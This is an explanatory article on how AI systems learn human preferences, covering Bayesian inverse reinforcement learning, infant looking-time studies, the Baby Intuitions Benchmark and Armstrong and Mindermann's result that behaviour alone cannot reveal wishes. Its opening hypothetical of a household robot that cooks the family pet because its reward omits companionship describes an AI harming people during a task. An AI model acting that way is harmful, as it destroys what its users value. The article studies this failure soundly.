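# How AI systems learn what people want without starting from human priors

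## What a prior is and why machines lack the human one

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can find out what people want when nobody has fully written it down. It draws on statistics, robotics and the psychology of how people understand one another. The basic difficulty is that a person's words and actions always fit more than one explanation, so a learner needs starting assumptions to choose between them. People have many of these assumptions and rarely notice them, while a machine has only those that its designers and training data supply.

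In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a domestic robot that cleans the house, monitors the security system and prepares meals without supervision. It correctly infers that the family's pet has high nutritional value and serves the animal for dinner, not out of malice but because it does not recognise the pet's social and emotional place in the family. Sarma and Hay expect that odd behaviour in other tasks would probably give some warning first. They also point out that the boundary between companion and food is hard to state, since on a farm the same animal may be both.

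Suppose the owner in the story asks for a nourishing dinner. The *intention* is what the owner wants from that one request, which is a meal. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that lasts beyond the request. Tonight and next year, the owner would rather have beans and a living dog than stew and a dead one. The owner doesn't mention the dog because no human cook would need to be told to spare it. This makes the request *underspecified*, meaning that it fits several different intentions. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, which puts preferences in a form a machine can use. A reward function that counts nutrition but omits companionship is enough to make a robot act like the one in the story.

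Designers can also leave the robot to infer the reward function from observed behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system has the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. The robot would watch the family walk the dog and pay the vet, and look for a reward function that explains both. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several can fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations. The robot therefore needs some way to favour certain reward functions over others.

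### Bayes' rule and the household pet

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning provides one. The robot begins with a *prior*: how probable it takes each hypothesis to be before it sees the evidence in question. The hypotheses here are two reward functions, one on which the pet is a companion and one on which it is food. Each has a *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines prior and evidence into a *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. With r for a reward function and D for the observed behaviour:

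p(r | D) = p(D | r) × p(r) / p(D)

The likelihood requires a model of how people act on their preferences. Bajgar and colleagues use the standard one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, with later rewards discounted, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is near zero, people act almost at random, so the robot learns almost nothing from watching them.

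For two hypotheses the sum is easiest in odds. Dividing Bayes' rule for "companion" by Bayes' rule for "food" removes p(D) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose each observation of the family with the pet is three times as likely if the pet is a companion as if it is food. Each observation then triples the odds that the pet is a companion. Suppose also that the robot must reach odds of 9,999 to 1, a probability of 99.99%, before it treats the question as settled. The number of observations it needs depends on its starting odds.

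| Starting odds, companion to food | Observations until "companion" is more probable | Observations until at least 9,999 to 1 | Odds at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 0 | 5 | 24,057 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 9 | 19,683 to 1 |
| 1 to 99 | 5 | 13 | about 16,104 to 1 |
| 0 | never | never | 0 |

The good prior saves four observations, and the bad one requires four more. The symmetry is clearer in logarithms, which the explanatory site Arbital recommends in its article *Bayes' rule*, because evidence then adds instead of multiplying. Each observation contributes about 1.6 bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. A prior amounts to evidence that the learner does not have to collect, and starting at 99 to 1 is worth about 6.6 bits.

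The second column matters more for the dog. After four observations, the badly started robot has reached only 81 to 99 and still classifies the pet as food. If it acts on the more probable hypothesis, the harm happens during those four observations, even if more observations would reliably have corrected it. Sarma and Hay likewise argue that a more accurate starting point lets a system learn from fewer examples and so do less damage while learning.

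These counts are optimistic because they treat the observations as independent. Nine walks round the same block are much weaker evidence than nine independent observations, since whatever explains the first walk probably explains the others.

A prior of zero is worse than any other bad prior because zero multiplied by any number is still zero, so no evidence can raise it. A designer can set a prior to zero unintentionally by leaving a possibility off the list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup while a person pushes the arm down to keep the cup near the table. None of the robot's hypotheses about what the person might care about involves distance from the table, so it treats the push as evidence for one of the hypotheses it does have, all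 of which are wrong. Tracking uncertainty carefully does not help, because the robot only compares these hypotheses with one another and never checks whether any of them is correct.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot estimate β along with the preference. If the person's pushes look close to random under every hypothesis, the fault probably lies in the list of hypotheses. They acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis may still explain a push fairly well, and the robot will then attribute the rest to human clumsiness. This will happen more often with a richer set of hypotheses.

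Most current systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit the data. These systems do not list hypotheses and their probabilities, so the part of a prior is played by *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and have to guess another valid string. One learner offers "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. Another offers "3,4 -> 3", because it reuses a character from the example. Both guesses are consistent with the data. Similarly, a robot that has seen a family decline to eat its brown dog could conclude that the family does not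 eat pets or that it does not eat brown animals.

### What people share, and the mind as a model

A human guest in that kitchen would not consider the second conclusion. Guest and family have bodies that get hungry, tired and hurt in similar ways, and they share drives such as attachment, fear and play. They all grew up in someone's care. Their language distinguishes pets from livestock, and their culture has customs about where each animal belongs. Sarma and Hay divide the sources of human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several millennia of social and cultural development, and propose that a machine start from the mammalian part. No two people share all of this background, as the farm shows, but they usually share enough for a guest to understand what a dog basket by the stove means.

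Simulation theory, an influential view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), holds that people also have a shortcut for understanding others, which is to use their own minds as a model. To guess an opponent's next move, a chess player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what move to make, and expects the opponent to do the same. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols point out that an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave in given weather either by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by building a model and testing it. A person predicting another person doesn't have to build a model, because they can use their own mind.

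This shortcut works only to the extent that the two minds are similar. Daniel Dennett objected that when he imagines being a suspension bridge in the wind, what comes to mind depends on what he knows of physics, and he asked why imagining another person's beliefs should be any different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman agreed that simulating a radically different system requires a theory of it, but replied that two human minds are similar enough for a process in one to stand in for a process in the other. A machine trying to predict a person is closer to Dennett imagining the bridge than to one person imagining another.

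*Human Values Are Contingent*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to AI. People wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe, perhaps because ancestral primates found it easiest to predict their neighbours by reusing their own brains. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, has no humanlike brain to reuse. An AI has no toes and no nervous system that signals pain, so it must build its model of people from the outside. In the essay *Sympathetic Minds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and argues that brains are so complex that a human who studied them the way we study gravity or a car, without using their own brain as a stand-in, would fail even to come up with good hypotheses.

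This is a persuasive account of where a machine starts, but a weaker prediction of where it must end up. A rival to simulation theory, the theory-theory, holds that people rely on tacit laws about the mind, such as that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will produce it will take that action, other things being equal. Some of its defenders think children build up these laws from evidence, much as scientists do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many in the field now think neither theory is enough alone. Heal herself accepts that nobody can work out a drug's mental effects by imagining having taken it, and that this requires information about the drug. If part of human understanding is knowledge of this sort, a machine can in principle learn that part from data.

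The shortcut also misleads people. *Affective states influence emotion perception*, a psychological study, describes how people project their own feelings onto others, which is efficient when they have had similar experiences but produces errors when they haven't. The designers who never thought to mention the dog made a related error when they assumed that what was obvious to them would be obvious to the robot.

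### Three meanings of "from scratch"

People often describe machines as learning about human wishes from scratch. They may be referring to any of three quite different situations.

In machine learning, "learning from scratch" usually means that a network's weights start as random numbers, so its outputs are garbage at first and improve with training, as Steven Byrnes explains in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). Byrnes stresses that such a learner is not a blank slate, because its learning rule, architecture and settings such as the learning rate are set beforehand and make some patterns easier to learn than others. He suspects that more than 90% of the human brain also learns from scratch in this sense, the main exceptions being the brainstem and hypothalamus. If he is right, a newborn's advantage over an untrained network comes less from stored knowledge than from built-in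 reactions and a well-adapted way of learning.

Because of its random start, a language model needs far more data than a child. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, compare the tens of millions of words that make a child fluent with the tens of trillions used to train a modern language model, and attribute the gap to what the child and the model each bring to the data. Griffiths and colleagues draw the same inference, and add that language models trained on only as much text as a child receives are much less impressive. Both comparisons concern language, and neither measures how much evidence a machine needs to learn what people want.

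"From scratch" can also describe a pretrained model being used for the first time. *Pretraining* is the first and largest training stage of a language model, in which it learns to predict text. A pretrained model has processed an enormous amount of writing, including a good deal about pets and food, and the general expectations it has learned can be useful with a new user. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from an untrained one, including some that let it learn from a few examples. But the model still has no information about this particular user, such as whether the household keeps its rabbits as pets or for food.

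The remaining sense concerns the objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines a game in which human and robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not initially know. Such a robot could know a great deal about the world and about people in general and still start from scratch in this sense. The robot is deliberately designed to begin without this knowledge. Stuart Russell, one of the originators of inverse reinforcement learning, has proposed that a beneficial machine should aim only to realise human preferences, begin uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

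The language models that people use in 2026 are already pretrained when they encounter a new user. Their weights are random only at the very start of pretraining. Systems with a deliberately unknown objective are found mostly in research. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on grid worlds, a simulated lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games. A chatbot does have to work out what each user wants, but its developers have already trained it towards aims of their own, such as following instructions. The claim that machines lack the human prior is therefore exactly true of an untrained network. A finished language model has acquired a substitute from human writing, and how well that substitute matches the human prior has to be measured.

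### Where a prior can sit

Designers can write a prior down as an explicit starting assumption. In Bajgar and colleagues' method, the prior is a probability distribution over reward functions. The training objective includes a penalty that grows as the learned posterior moves away from the prior, so the demonstrations have to be informative enough to outweigh it. Anyone can inspect such a prior and change it. The drawback is that somebody has to think of what to include, such as the table in the robot arm example.

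A model's architecture can also contain a prior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of linear regression, where choosing the model means assuming that the quantities have a straight-line relationship. Similarly, convolutional networks suit images because of how their designers arranged the connections. However, architecture can encode little about people, and it is hard to see how an arrangement of layers could encode a family's love for its dog. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe the built-in biases of a language model as generic pressures towards smoothness and compositionality, which carry no information even about what a language can be.

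The remaining place to put a prior is the training data, because what a network learns first affects how it generalises later. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), language models train on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music or protein sequences before any language training. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich leave out the language training altogether. They trained a model of 300 million weights on 150 billion tokens from randomly generated artificial languages. Every sequence came from a new language, so the model could predict well only by inferring that language's rules from the earlier text. They then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in six real languages, none of which it had seen. Its prediction loss fell from eight bits per byte, equivalent to guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes, which suggests that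 the artificial languages had given it expectations about what real ones are like.

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) used training to transfer an explicit Bayesian prior to a neural network, which could then learn both from a handful of examples and from complex natural text. The prior transferred much more readily to an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, than to a transformer, the design behind current language models. All of these experiments concern the structure of sequences. Giving a network expectations about families and their pets in the same way would require training data that describe people.

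## What infants expect of other people, and how machines compare

To give a machine the priors that humans start with, people first need to know what those priors are. They are hard to identify in adults, because years of language and custom obscure them. Developmental psychologists instead study infants, who have had only months to learn. Infants can't answer questions, so much of the evidence comes from how long they look at things.

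### Measuring surprise by looking time

In what psychologists call the violation-of-expectation method, an experimenter shows an infant the same kind of event several times, then shows two new events. One looks like the earlier events but makes little sense to an observer who understood what was happening in them. The other looks different but makes sense. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect, so an infant who noticed only how the earlier events looked would look longer at the event that looks different, while one who understood them would look longer at the event that looks familiar.

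*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) recounts a classic study of infants' looking times. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants aged five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left and ignored a bear on the right. The toys then switched places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, even though it had reached left before. They apparently expected the hand to go for the ball, whichever side it was on.

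In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a big circle. They then took the obstacle away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump, which was now pointless, than when it went straight across. Later experiments found the same result with people, puppets and other shapes.

These findings correspond to the assumptions that actions aim at objects and that people take efficient routes to what they want. Both assumptions rule out many hypotheses about what a person wants. Without the first, a robot that sees someone walk to the fridge every morning could conclude that the person wants to be in that corner of the kitchen. Without the second, it could infer little from a detour.

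Other studies suggest that infants know more than this. Nine- and 13-month-olds looked longer when an actor reached for a toy the same actor had earlier passed over, but they did not expect a different actor to avoid that toy. Twelve-month-olds treated pulling a cloth as a way to get the toy lying on it. Researchers disagree more about the mechanism, and according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), it is unsettled whether infants' reasoning refers to goals and mental states at all.

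### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues turned these experiments into a test that both infants and machines can take. The videos show a flat grid from above, in which simple shapes without eyes or limbs play the parts of agents, objects and tools. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by a test trial with an expected or an unexpected outcome. There are five sets of tasks:

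- *Preference*: an agent that has always gone to one of two objects should still go to it after the objects change places.
- *Multi-agent*: that preference belongs to that agent, and says little about a newcomer.
- *Inaccessible goals*: an agent may settle for the other object when walls surround its favourite, but not otherwise.
- *Efficiency*: an agent that has taken short routes should take a short route when the walls move. An agent that has wandered about for no reason creates no such expectation.
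- *Instrumental actions*: an agent that fetches a key to remove a barrier should stop fetching it once the barrier is no longer in the way.

A neural network trains on 28,000 simpler episodes, all with expected outcomes, and learns to predict either the agent's next move or the next frame of the video. Its largest prediction error during a test video serves as the measure of surprise. The network passes if this error is larger for the unexpected outcome than for the expected one, so guessing scores 50%.

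Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks in detail. On the preference task, one scored 26.3%, much worse than guessing, because it had learned that agents head for a particular place. Woodward's infants had rejected this interpretation. The other two scored about 48% and usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The training episodes included agents that consistently chose the same object wherever it was, but both objects were always close by. The networks learned those episodes well but did not apply the pattern at longer distances. Their inductive bias favoured a different generalisation from the one an infant makes.

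The models did much better on efficiency, at 82% to 89% overall, because they were good at finding the shortest path. But the two networks that scored near chance on preference also predicted short routes for agents that had been wandering, so they had learned to expect short paths regardless of how a particular agent had behaved.

Later networks improved on some tasks. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) reports that a video transformer built by Hein and Diepold scored 80.8% on the preference task but only 49.2% on the multi-agent task. It had learned that agents have preferences, but not to keep track of which agent had which preference. The paper's own network, IRENE, represents each frame as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. It raised the multi-agent score to 74.9%, but its preference score was 48.5%, back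 at chance. IRENE also gets the graph from data files supplied with the videos, so it doesn't have to pick out the objects itself.

### How 11-month-olds did on the same test

The benchmark's designers derived its correct answers from earlier infant studies, most of which used richer displays. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues checked those answers by showing the benchmark's videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. They divided the benchmark into six tasks and tested 47 to 49 infants on each.

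The infants looked longer when an agent switched to a new object and when an efficient agent took a needlessly long route. Both results replicated those of a smaller first experiment, although the result for objects was only narrowly statistically significant in the larger one. On the other four tasks the infants showed no reliable difference. Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons for each failure. In the multi-agent task, for example, the new agent appeared only in the expected outcome, and its novelty may have held the infants' attention. In another, the key was a tool the infants had never handled. These explanations are plausible but untested, and infants have not yet shown on these tasks all the abilities that the benchmark is based on.

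The same paper compared the infants with the three original networks and found that none resembled them. An imaginary observer equally surprised by everything came closer to the infants' pattern (an error of 0.143) than any of the networks did (0.297 to 0.492). This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the infants showed no clear difference on four of the six tasks, which makes them look rather like that observer. The preference task is better evidence, because the infants had a definite expectation there and the networks had either none or the wrong one.

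Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has been wandering. The evidence is thin because the infants' reaction to the wandering agent was not significant by itself, and the conclusion depends on finding no significant difference between that reaction and their reaction to the efficient agent.

### A model with the assumptions written in

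In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) wrote the assumptions about agents into their model by hand, instead of having a network learn them, and used Bayes' rule to infer the rest.

Each agent in their model has a preference, expressed as a probability of choosing each object, and an efficiency β. In every trial, the agent rules out any object it can't reach and picks a goal from the rest according to its preference. It then plans a route and follows it with Boltzmann rationality, so a higher β makes its path more direct. The model is *hierarchical* because it has priors over preference and efficiency. This lets it learn an agent's preference and efficiency over the eight familiarisation trials, and it starts afresh when a new agent appears.

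The prior over preferences is a Dirichlet distribution, which acts as if the observer had already seen each object chosen α times. With two objects and the same α for both, an agent that has chosen the blue object n times in N trials will choose it next with probability

(n + α) / (N + 2α)

With α = 1, a value chosen here for illustration, one choice of blue raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and eight in a row raise it to 9/10. With α = 0.1, a single choice raises it to about 0.92, because a low α means assuming that agents tend to have strong preferences, without assuming which colour they prefer. Much of what infants seem to bring to these videos is a similar expectation that a stranger wants something and will keep wanting it, even though they don't know what it is.

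In the test trial, the model measures how much its beliefs about the agent's goal and efficiency change, and how poorly it can explain what happens. It combines these three measures into a plausibility rating. The table lists the model's and the networks' scores as percentages, alongside the infants' results.

| Task set | Three original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model | 11-month-olds |
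|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 to 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 | Looked longer at the unexpected outcome |
| Multi-agent | 48.2 to 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 | No reliable difference |
| Inaccessible goals | 74.0 to 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 | No reliable difference |
| Efficiency | 82.5 to 88.8 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 | Looked longer, if the agent had been efficient |
| Instrumental actions | 67.0 to 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 | No reliable difference |

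The model that produced these impressive scores had a lot of help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also supplied the rules of the grid, including how agents move, what each step costs and how keys work. The model did not watch the videos, because it had direct access to the position of everything in them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the weights in its plausibility rating on synthetic episodes, which Bortoletto and colleagues describe as similar to the test set. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare their network with the model because of this tuning and the model's strong assumptions.

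*AGENT* (2021), a related benchmark with 3D scenes, gave a similar result. A Bayesian planner generalised better than a neural network, but it needed an accurate reconstruction of each scene and a built-in model of the physics. So the right assumptions about agents make it possible to learn from a few examples, at least once something else has worked out what is in the scene. Such models are much harder to write for a kitchen than for a grid with two shapes in it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the difficulty grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

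### Newer models and real scenes

The multimodal models of 2026 take in images or video along with text, so nobody has to list the objects for them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of these models on 522 questions about pictures and clips that people find easy, such as why someone has stopped running after a bus. Adults answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. On questions about social understanding, which cover intentions, beliefs, roles and norms, it scored 46.1% against 89.1% for people. Social understanding was the weakest of the four areas for 21 of the 25 models.

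The comparison shows that in late 2026, people were still far better than the models at working out what others were doing from a short look. It doesn't prove that the models still lack the infant's assumptions about people, because the test is not an infant test and many of the errors had a different source. Of the failures that Guo and colleagues classified across all four areas, 53% came from misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or which way it was facing. A model that mistakes who is holding the bus door will misread the passenger's intention even if its assumptions about passengers are good. Another 41% came from failing to infer something that the picture implied without showing, which includes people's motives.

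### Do infants prefer helpers?

Some psychologists have credited infants with much more than assumptions about goals. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two puppets, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. This result started a line of research that some took as evidence of an innate moral core. If they were right, the human prior would include a rudimentary preference for people who help others, and anyone building a machine might want to copy that preference.

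Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the finding. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice tried to replicate a version in which puppets help or hinder someone opening a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. In the two replications, 15 of 24 and 12 of 24 did, neither significantly different from chance.

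Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with videos from Hamlin's laboratory and Hamlin's advice on procedure. Of 32 infants, 16 chose the helper. That result is about 4.6 times as probable if infants have no preference as it would be if every rate of choosing the helper were equally likely. Hamlin's laboratory had earlier used the same videos, and 23 of 32 infants chose the helper. Schlingloff and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 26 studies, which found an overall preference for helpers but larger effects from Hamlin and collaborators than from independent groups. The meta-analysis also includes a warning that negative results may have gone unpublished.

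The largest test came from 37 laboratories on five continents, working through the ManyBabies consortium. They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and analysed data from 567. In the social condition, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object and there was nobody to help, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up.

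Hamlin's group has since reported a positive result with a different scene and a different measure. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants a bear that kept dropping its ball, one rabbit that gave it back and another that ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6. But the preference depended on the rabbits behaving more consistently than people usually do. When one rabbit behaved out of character in the last of its five appearances, the evidence for a preference became mixed, and when it did so in the first, the preference disappeared.

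These results can all be true, because infants' looking in the ball experiment is a different measure from their reaching in the hill experiment. Woo and colleagues cite meta-analyses to argue that the preference is robust across the literature. Even so, the hill experiment can no longer support the claim of an inborn moral prior. The ball experiment can't support it either, because people have helped 11-month-olds many times a day for most of a year. These experiments therefore don't give AI designers a dependable moral starting point to copy.

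The failures cast less doubt on the findings about goals. An infant has to work out what the climber wants to see one puppet as helping, but may do so and still have no preference between the puppets. Some caution is still warranted. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a 2026 review of ten years of ManyBabies projects, concludes that some findings about infants replicate well and others don't, and that current methods have limitations that larger samples alone can't fix.

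### Inborn or learned early

Much of the adult prior is clearly learned, since no newborn knows what a key or a ladder is for. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game to remove familiar cues without changing the rules. Without some of these cues, players took more than twenty minutes instead of about two. The study tested expectations about objects, not about other people's wishes, but it gives some idea of how much adults rely on prior knowledge.

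It is less clear what underlies infants' expectations about goals and efficiency, and Stojnić and colleagues describe three accounts. Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants have a small, unified set of abstract concepts about agents. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues hold that infants intuitively understand mental states. Woodward thinks that infants build their knowledge piece by piece from their own experience of acting, so that a baby who has learned to reach for things begins to understand reaching.

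Findings from newborns offer some support for an inborn basis. *When shapes are more than shapes* reviews evidence that babies look preferentially at faces, eyes and living movement from birth, and within a couple of days at simple shapes that seem to move by themselves. Infants also apply their expectations to things they can hardly have learned about directly, such as faceless shapes seen from above. But experience may also matter. In most studies where infants understood a tool, it was already familiar or they had handled it first. A preference for looking at faces also doesn't show that newborns expect people to act in a particular way. By five months, the age of Woodward's youngest infants, a baby has seen many hands reach for objects.

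The two sides are partly compatible. An infant with an inborn tendency to watch faces and moving things could learn about goals from what it sees. This is close to Byrnes's picture, in which built-in reactions steer a brain that mostly learns from scratch. The experiments do not yet show how much inborn tendencies and learning each contribute.

Whether infants learn their expectations of other people matters for machines, because a network might learn them too, given comparable experience. The benchmark does not provide that experience. As Gandhi and colleagues point out, infants probably need only the eight familiarisation videos, while the networks had thousands, but infants also have months of experience living among people, and the benchmark's rules allow a model to have prior training too.

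## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

Infants who expect agents to move efficiently can infer a moving shape's goal from its path. Adults' goals are harder to infer, because adults often do things they would rather not do. Someone who smokes every evening may enjoy it, or may have spent years trying to stop. To distinguish these cases, a learner that sees only the smoking needs an account of how the person's wishes turn into actions, and of how that process goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't infer this account from any amount of behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations.

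### Any behaviour fits any wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. The *planner* p is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's good sense, biases and forgetfulness. Its output is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

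p(R) = π

The learner has to infer the pair (p, R) from π. The set-up assumes it already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so more observation can't help. Ng and Russell found a milder ambiguity in optimal behaviour, which a learner can reduce by watching the person in a wide range of environments. New environments need not help a learner that doesn't know how rational the person is.

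The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects them:

for all π and all R, there is a p such that p(R) = π

Any behaviour is compatible with any wishes, because for any policy π there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also shows that for any planner p and any policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π. A learner with a mistaken idea of how people plan can therefore still find wishes that explain everything it sees, as long as the planner it imagines could produce that behaviour.

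A helper that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of harm. Write V*(R) for the most reward that any policy could earn under R, and V(π, R) for what the helper earns by following π. The difference between them is the helper's shortfall. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved, for a closely related problem, that for any policy π

max over R of shortfall(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of shortfall(π′, R)

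Whatever the helper does, its choice will be at least half as bad as the worst possible choice under some reward function that fits the evidence.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

A planner that ignores all wishes is absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses by applying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. For a planner p, they write −p for the planner that treats each reward function R as p would treat its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R).

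Their second theorem concerns the pair (p*, R*) that matches sensible human judgement about what the person wants and where they go wrong. In its informal version, it has two parts:

- There are degenerate pairs that produce the same behaviour as (p*, R*) and are simpler.
- The pair (−p*, −R*), in which the person wants the exact opposite, also produces the same behaviour and is about as simple.

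The argument starts with three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward function, all built from the policy π. In the first, the planner always outputs π and the reward function is zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing and follows π automatically. In the second, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so the person wants to do exactly what they do. The third negates both parts of the second, so the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

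Now take a program that outputs any pair (p, R) compatible with the behaviour, including the true one. A few extra lines can apply p to R, which gives π, and then build one of the degenerate pairs from π. If those extra lines cost at most c bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest one. Negating both parts of (p*, R*) gives (−p*, −R*), and negating them again restores the original, so the complexities of these two pairs also differ by at most c bits.

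Armstrong and Mindermann prove these inequalities. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the true pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. The true pair must specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes what these people would pay, but it doesn't label any part of the price as a mistake. People also disagree about such labels. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another study some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. The labels therefore seem to contain information that the behaviour lacks.

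Two hypotheses that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a gap of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. In the paper's 2018 conference reviews, one reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constant c and complained that the draft did not justify its assumption about the complexity of the true pair. The reviewer found the reply on the second point convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version still gives no number for c, so simplicity might favour the true wishes over their exact opposite by a useful margin. Nobody has shown that it does, and even that would not rule out the degenerate pairs.

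### Four explanations of one smoker

Suppose a person smokes every evening, and a learner considers four explanations. It gives each a prior probability of 1/4.

| Planner | Reward function | After any number of evenings | After one expression of regret | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | In favour of smoking | 1/4 | 1/18 | Buy cigarettes |
| Anti-rational, always picks the worst option | Against smoking | 1/4 | 4/9 | Remove the cigarettes |
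| Ignores reward | Zero everywhere | 1/4 | 1/18 | Nothing |
| Driven by craving | Against smoking | 1/4 | 4/9 | Help the person quit |

All four explanations predict with certainty that the person will smoke tonight, so seeing them smoke has a likelihood of 1 under each. The likelihood ratio between any two explanations is therefore 1, which leaves their odds unchanged, and after a thousand such evenings each still has a probability of 1/4.

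One evening the person says, "I wish I hadn't." Suppose the learner assumes that people say such things with probability 0.8 if their reward function is against smoking and 0.1 otherwise. Two of the four explanations have a reward function against smoking, so the prior probability that the person does not want to smoke is 0.5. Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

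The learner can infer from this one remark what it could not infer from a thousand evenings of behaviour, but only because of the assumption about regret. Another learner might assume instead that contented smokers make the remark with probability 0.8, to please their doctors, and that everybody else makes it with probability 0.1. The same remark would then lower the probability that the person does not want to smoke from 0.5 to about 0.18.

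Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a *normative assumption*. It concerns what counts as a person's real preference and what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot establish it. To check the figure of 0.8, a researcher would need a group of people whose real preferences were already known, and knowing those preferences would require another normative assumption.

The assumption about regret also leaves the anti-rational smoker and the craving smoker tied at 4/9. Either way, the person would be better off without cigarettes, but the tie matters for their other choices, because an anti-rational person would also hate the friends they see and the dinner they eat. The learner needs a further assumption to break the tie, such as that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

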